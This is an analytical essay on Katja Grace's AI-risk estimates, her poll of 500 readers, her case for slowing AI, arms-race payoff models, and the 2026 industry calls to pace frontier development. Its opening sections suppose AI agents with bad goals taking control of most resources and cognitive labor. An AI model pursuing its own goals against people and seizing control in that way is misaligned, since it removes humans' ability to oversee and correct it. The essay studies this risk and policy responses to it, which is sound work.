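In her 2023 talk, Grace put the overall chance that AI causes human extinction or a similar loss of the future at 19%, nearly four times the median answer in her survey that year. She gave the scenario in which AI agents with bad goals take control about an 18% chance. To reach that figure, she estimated where the world's "cognitive labor," or useful thinking, would go once AI did most of it.

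Grace guessed that agents would do 28% of all cognitive labor, spend half of it on their own goals, and have bad goals half the time, so 7% of all cognitive labor would go towards bad goals. Tools would do the other 72%. If agents captured a fifth of that and again had bad goals half the time, they would add another 7%, for a total of about 14%. But an average of 14% could describe many safe worlds and a few terrible ones. When she modeled the uncertainty in each guess, bad goals received more cognitive labor than good ones in 27% of worlds. She lowered this to 18% because agents with different bad goals would get in each other's way, and because property and money matter as well as thinking.

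Grace said she had made these numbers up and might change them the next day. A later interview, *AI Probability Trees*, shows how loosely her numbers are tied to the reasoning. She estimated a 50% chance that by 2040 AI could run a civil service department with a hundredth of the staff, a 70% chance that agents would then control most resources, a 90% chance that they would achieve their goals and a 50% chance that those goals would be bad. These multiply to about 16%, and a small allowance for government action lowers the result to 15%. She had first put the chance of bad goals at 25%, which would have halved the result, but raised it because the total seemed too low.

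Grace still argues that the danger is real. Grace (2026), in *Understand why AI is a doom-risk in 39 captivating minutes*, recommends a podcast version of her case for existential risk. In another 2026 post, she writes that a flood of new cognitive labor would probably not threaten extinction by itself, and neither would new agents with different values. She fears the combination, because most of the new labor might end up serving the new agents.

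### Ten arguments and 500 readers

AI could also cause catastrophe in ways that do not depend on the three premises. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (Grace and Young, 2024) describes a possible mechanism in each argument except the last, and lists counterarguments to all ten. Several of the arguments do not require AI with goals of its own, so Grace's doubts about goal-directedness and learned values do not apply to them. For example, AI could speed up the invention of weapons that more people could then obtain, or give one group of humans the power to impose a future that others would find appalling.

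AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?* describes how Grace and Young also tested the arguments on the American public. They polled about 570 people in four rounds, with 500 in the main round. Participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one argument, rated how compelling it was, and then estimated the chance again. Some participants read a control text, which had the same introduction as the others but argued only that AI might contribute substantially to music production.

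In the main round, 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% gave the same answer. If people who changed their answer had been equally likely to go up or down, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance roughly one time in fifteen. The text about music was the third most compelling of the eleven but the third worst at raising estimates. In the first round, which included counterarguments, 21 people lowered their estimates and 7 raised them.

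Grace calls the poll small and scrappy, and it is weak evidence about which arguments are sound. It does suggest that people can call an argument compelling without being persuaded by it. The appeal to expert opinion, which cited the kind of figures that Grace's own surveys produce, performed worst. Before reading any arguments, participants had put the risk at 24% on average, with a median of 11%. One commenter suggested that they lowered their estimates after reading that experts' figures were closer to 5%.

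## The case for slowing AI, and the objections to it

Most people who feared that AI would destroy humanity worked on making it safe before it arrived. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) asked why so few of them had tried to delay it. She argued that they had dismissed slowing AI without enough thought, and that none of the usual objections justifies dismissing it out of hand. This is a weaker claim than saying that anyone should slow AI. Grace wrote that she "could go either way" on whether any near-term measure is a good idea, though she tentatively guessed yes.

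Grace uses "slowing" to mean reducing the general speed of AI progress, moving effort away from the riskiest work, or halting some kinds of work until people can be confident that they are safe. The mildest measure is to avoid speeding AI up, for example by not devoting a career or a fortune to it, and many people in AI safety already accepted this. Going further, researchers could refuse to do work they think might kill everyone, and labs could publish less or agree in advance on when to pause. Governments could regulate AI, perhaps by limiting the production and sale of chips. The most demanding measure would be an international agreement. Grace suspects that when people hear "slow down AI" they picture either a utopian treaty or terrorism, and stop thinking. But someone who doubts that China would ever sign a treaty can still support other measures, such as labs publishing less.

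Grace objects most strongly to a double standard. People in AI safety had spent a decade and a half trying to design a superintelligence that would be both safe and first. When that proved very hard, they still dismissed coordination to slow AI as too ambitious. She doubts that persuading people to hold off is much harder than building a safe machine capable of taking over the world before anyone builds a dangerous one. Her criticism of this attitude is fair, but it doesn't show that coordination would work, since both tasks may be too hard.

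### Technologies that people have held back

Grace argues that restraint in developing technology is ordinary. She lists technologies, including nuclear power, genetically modified food and geoengineering, that she guesses are valuable but that develop far more slowly than they could because people worry about safety or ethics.

One of her examples is vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that she says kills 500,000 people a year. The US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of these vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s. The ban is evidence that a regulator can hold back a valuable product for decades. But many people may have died because of it, so it is weaker evidence that slowing a technology is wise.

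Early genetic engineering is a closer precedent for voluntary restraint by AI labs. In the 1970s the researchers who had learned to splice DNA organized a moratorium, then agreed at the Asilomar conference on guidelines that ruled out certain experiments. But the moratorium was short, the field was small enough for its leaders to meet in one place, and companies did not yet have much money at stake.

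Human genetic modification is Grace's best example of restraint across borders. Hardly anyone in any country pursues it, although no treaty forbids it worldwide and she thinks it would make countries more competitive. China imprisoned a scientist who edited babies' genes there. The temptation is weaker than with AI, however, because a modified child takes decades to grow up, while an AI model can earn money within months.

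Her example of secrecy is less helpful to her case. In the 1940s the physicist Leo Szilárd and his colleagues arranged for journals to hold back nuclear research that might have helped Germany. Szilárd also worked on the American bomb, so the secrecy was part of a race to build one.

Some technologies stall even when nobody resists them. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mold killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, though bacterial illness was killing about 300,000 Americans a year. Grace concludes that economic forces are weaker than people think. AI has already attracted far more money and talent than penicillin had in the 1930s, so the comparison shows only that commercial pressure doesn't always prevail.

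Grace adds that people can coordinate without a treaty. Almost nobody eats sand, for example, because nobody gains by it. If building advanced AI were equally bad for the builder, spreading good information might be enough to stop it.

### Is AI an arms race?

Many people reply that if careful people slow down, someone less careful will win. Grace answers with a series of games in which two players each choose whether to build. In the classic arms race, building costs 1 unit, and a player who builds alone takes everything the other has, worth 10 units. She then adds a chance that building destroys everything both players own. The table gives one player's average payoffs.

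| What the players do | No disaster (arms race) | 50% chance of disaster | Certain disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither builds | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| You build, your rival doesn't | 9 | −1 | −11 |
| Your rival builds, you don't | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Both build | −1 | −6 | −11 |

In the arms race, you do better by building no matter what your rival does, but you both end up worse off if you both build than if neither does. Building is always a mistake when it is certain to cause disaster, but if the chance of disaster is 50%, your best move is to do what your rival does.

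The same payoffs also give the exact tipping points. Let *p* be the chance that building ends in disaster. Against a rival who builds, you get

building: (1 − *p*) × (−1) + *p* × (−11) = −1 − 10*p*

holding back: −10

If the rival races, building is therefore the better choice until *p* reaches 90%. If the rival holds back, building is worth 9 − 20*p* and holding back is worth 0, so building is better only until *p* reaches 45%. Between 45% and 90%, two players who trust each other can both hold back, but neither should hold back alone.

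The median researcher in Grace's surveys put the risk at about 5%, below these thresholds, which seems to weaken her case. But her payoffs make extinction no worse than losing to a rival, and she warns that all the numbers are made up. If extinction counts as a loss of 100 units instead of 10, building stops being the best reply to a restrained rival at a risk of about 8%. The threshold against a rival that races stays at 90% however bad extinction is, because one builder creates as much risk as two in this game, so holding back alone does not reduce the risk.

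In her 2023 essay for TIME, Grace lists considerations that could change the game, including how much the danger rises when another party speeds up. Suppose the risk is 20% if only your rival builds, and extinction still counts as −100. Holding back is then worth −28. Building is worth less than that if your joining in raises the risk above 27%, so an increase of about seven points is enough to make restraint the better reply even to a rival who races. Grace compares the situation to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore, where one person reasons that he could sprint more carefully than Bob, who might go for it anyway.

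Grace also considers how much one side's safety work protects everyone. In one example from her more detailed model, your best move is to work only on safety, even though that leaves you no chance of finishing first. The example assumes that the rival puts everything into speed and that half of your safety work carries over to them. It also assumes that a misaligned system, one whose aims differ from what people want, has a 7% chance of causing doom and another 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future.

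A simplified calculation shows why. If you both race, things go well 86% of the time. If you work only on safety, your rival wins, with an even chance that its system is aligned. Grace gives the rival a 95% chance of using an aligned system well, so the overall chance of a good outcome is 90.5%, halfway between 95% and 86%. But if you thought the rival had less than an 86% chance of using aligned AI well, racing would be better. People who disagree about racing with China may disagree about how likely China is to use aligned AI well.

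Companies are plainly racing, whatever their incentives. Grace returned to this point in April 2026 in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, where she imagines cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do, without knowing whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. Seeing the neighbors haul one in is no reason to want the biggest. The analogy distinguishes what people do from what would benefit them, but it makes restraint look better than her own table does. A city that leaves its horse outside is safe from the soldiers in it, whereas a rival's AI disaster would also kill the people who held back.

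### Overhang, and rivals who keep going

A pause could itself be dangerous. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that slowing AI increases the overhang, the unused computing power and ideas that build up while nobody is allowed to use them. Suppose that each year, better chips and algorithms quadruple what a lab can get from its budget. After a two-year ban, the lab could jump sixteenfold in one step, with no intermediate systems to learn from. The same progress makes the ban cheaper to break, as the notes in *Slow down AI* point out.

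Grace agrees that smoother progress may be safer, and that if developers can delay AI only for a limited time, they might do better to save the delay until AI is more advanced and safety research more useful. She thinks these considerations could go either way, and she doesn't claim to refute the objection. One possible reply is to limit chips as well as training, so that less computing power accumulates. Another is to impose and lift the limits gradually.

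*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause between a leader and a follower six months behind. If both sides keep to the pause, the follower would need 12 months to catch up at the start but less than six after two years, so cheating becomes more tempting. The last workable date for reviewing the agreement is around month 19, or month 25 if both sides match each other's safety research. Even so, a two-year mutual pause cuts the chance of global catastrophe in the model from 80% to 6.7%. The 80% reflects the danger assumed at the outset, and the benefit also depends on other assumptions. If AI takes twice as long to take off at full speed, the pause cuts the chance from 87% to 26%.

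Shah's other objection was that slowing would mostly hold back the developers who care about safety. If the public demanded limits on "AGI companies," the limits might cover companies with safety teams and miss firms that build equally powerful systems but call them tools. Grace argues that regulators don't need to understand AI to slow it, since clumsy rules slow things down every day. She is probably right about AI as a whole, but her argument doesn't answer Shah, because a clumsy rule could slow safety research or careful labs the most.

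The better reply is that a leader can use its lead to pause and work on safety. In the same model, if only the leader does this, the chance of catastrophe falls from 80% to 29%, and the follower overtakes after 12 months. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) likewise concludes that the leading country has room for about a year of delay. It cites an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the country is four to eight months ahead. None of this helps a careful developer that is already behind.

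### China, the labs and the price of delay

Grace disputes the common assumption that China would never slow down. She argues that if only fear of China keeps the United States from accepting limits, China is in an excellent position to propose them. Any government has reason to fear losing power to machines it can't control. She also mentions writing to about a thousand machine-learning researchers in Asia, of whom perhaps a hundred replied, in much the same way Americans would. Friendly replies from researchers are weak evidence of what governments would do, though, and a government that believes AI is safe enough has no reason to propose limits. In CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026), one expert said that slowing AI could be harder than negotiating the nuclear treaties of the Cold War.

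Campaigning might also turn AI developers against the people trying to make AI safe. Scott Alexander raised this objection in his August 2022 essay "Why Not Slow AI Progress?" (also released by the Astral Codex Ten Podcast, 2022). He asked readers to imagine a "fossil fuel community" in which oil companies and environmentalists went to the same parties, and said AI safety works like this. As Grace summarizes him, campaigners who criticized the labs would betray friends whose goodwill helps keep safety on the agenda, and would mostly discourage the most careful companies.

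Grace rejects the word "betray." Most AI researchers don't want to destroy the world, and many already think that AI might, so she sees asking them for caution as a way of cooperating with them. If safety advocates fear that the labs will punish them for speaking up, she says, they should describe it as fear of punishment. People outside the AI safety community can also campaign without betraying anyone. Alexander worried that the labs would stop being friendly, and Grace's reply doesn't show that they wouldn't.

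It is harder to dismiss the objection that, if advanced AI could cure most diseases, people will die waiting for it. Grace hopes that narrower systems could deliver much of the medical progress, and admits that others disagree. A rough calculation gives a stronger reply. About 60 million of the world's roughly eight billion people die each year, so even if advanced AI would end all death the day it arrived, a year's delay would lead to the deaths of less than 1% of the people alive. The delay would therefore be worth it if it lowered the chance of extinction by about three-quarters of a percentage point, even without counting people not yet born. The objection is sound against a delay that achieves nothing, but Grace gives reasons to expect a year to achieve something: safety research continues, politics changes, and public opinion can shift as fast as it did in February 2020, when people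 realized a pandemic was coming.

A reviewer on LessWrong, a forum popular with people who worry about AI, later judged the essay very influential and recalled that many people adopted slowing AI as a goal around the time it appeared. The reviewer thought most of Grace's arguments were good but disliked how people had acted on them. Campaigners had won support with complaints about lost jobs, copyright and disinformation, which would also count against many technologies that have made people better off. People persuaded by these complaints may back rules that do nothing to reduce the risk of extinction.

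### What pace do AI researchers want?

In 2023 Grace's team asked AI researchers what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose a slower rate, 27% the current one and 38% a faster one. The team told them to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally, so fear of falling behind careless rivals can't explain why most didn't choose a slower rate.

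Researchers were somewhat more cautious in the 2024 University College London survey, in which four in ten said that AI should not be developed as quickly as possible and 29% said that it should, according to Tech Brew. By November 2026, more than half of the researchers in another survey favored slowing or stopping frontier development, according to *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026). Opinion may well have moved, but these figures don't measure by how much, because the 2023 question was about AI progress in general and didn't offer stopping as an answer.

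### The calls to slow down in 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They warned that AI may soon automate AI research, and that competition stops any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to back international work on the technology and rules that would let the world control how fast automated AI research advances.

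This resembles the middle range of Grace's game, where each side would hold back if the others did. But the signatories asked for the means to slow down later, and Grace had complained in 2022 that people would discuss only that. *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, as saying that to "pause" is to step on the brakes, while to "pace" is to avoid strapping a giant rocket engine to the car. The statement doesn't mention Grace, and the LessWrong reviewer's testimony is about people in AI safety, so there is no good evidence that her essay led to the statement.

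The demands grew stronger in September. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, as writing that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. After a researcher resigned from Anthropic with a warning about the rush to superintelligence, Amodei published an essay calling on AI companies, including his own, to slow down, according to EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research*. EconoTimes asked in the headline whether this was a safety pause or a "strategic retreat." The suspicion is reasonable, because a company near the front keeps its place if everyone slows together.

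President Trump refused. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he told reporters (quoted in Hendrix 2026, *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*), though he allowed that the government could add guardrails. China dismissed the companies' campaign as a "Cold War tactic," according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*. Both governments reacted as if they were in an ordinary arms race, which Grace says may not be the case. The American public was more receptive. In five national polls that year, between 55% and 77% of adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down.

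In July the AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, Axios reported in *First look* (2026). *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* lists the group's options for pacing a lab, which include a temporary pause and a rule that labs use only models at least nine months old for AI research. Another option would require labs to reserve minimum shares of computing power for customers (70% in the group's example) and for published safety research (25%). Under another, outside assessors would cap each company's existential risk, at 1% a month in the example. A company that stayed at that cap for a year would run a risk of about 11%, twice the long-run risk from AI that the median researcher in Grace's survey expected.
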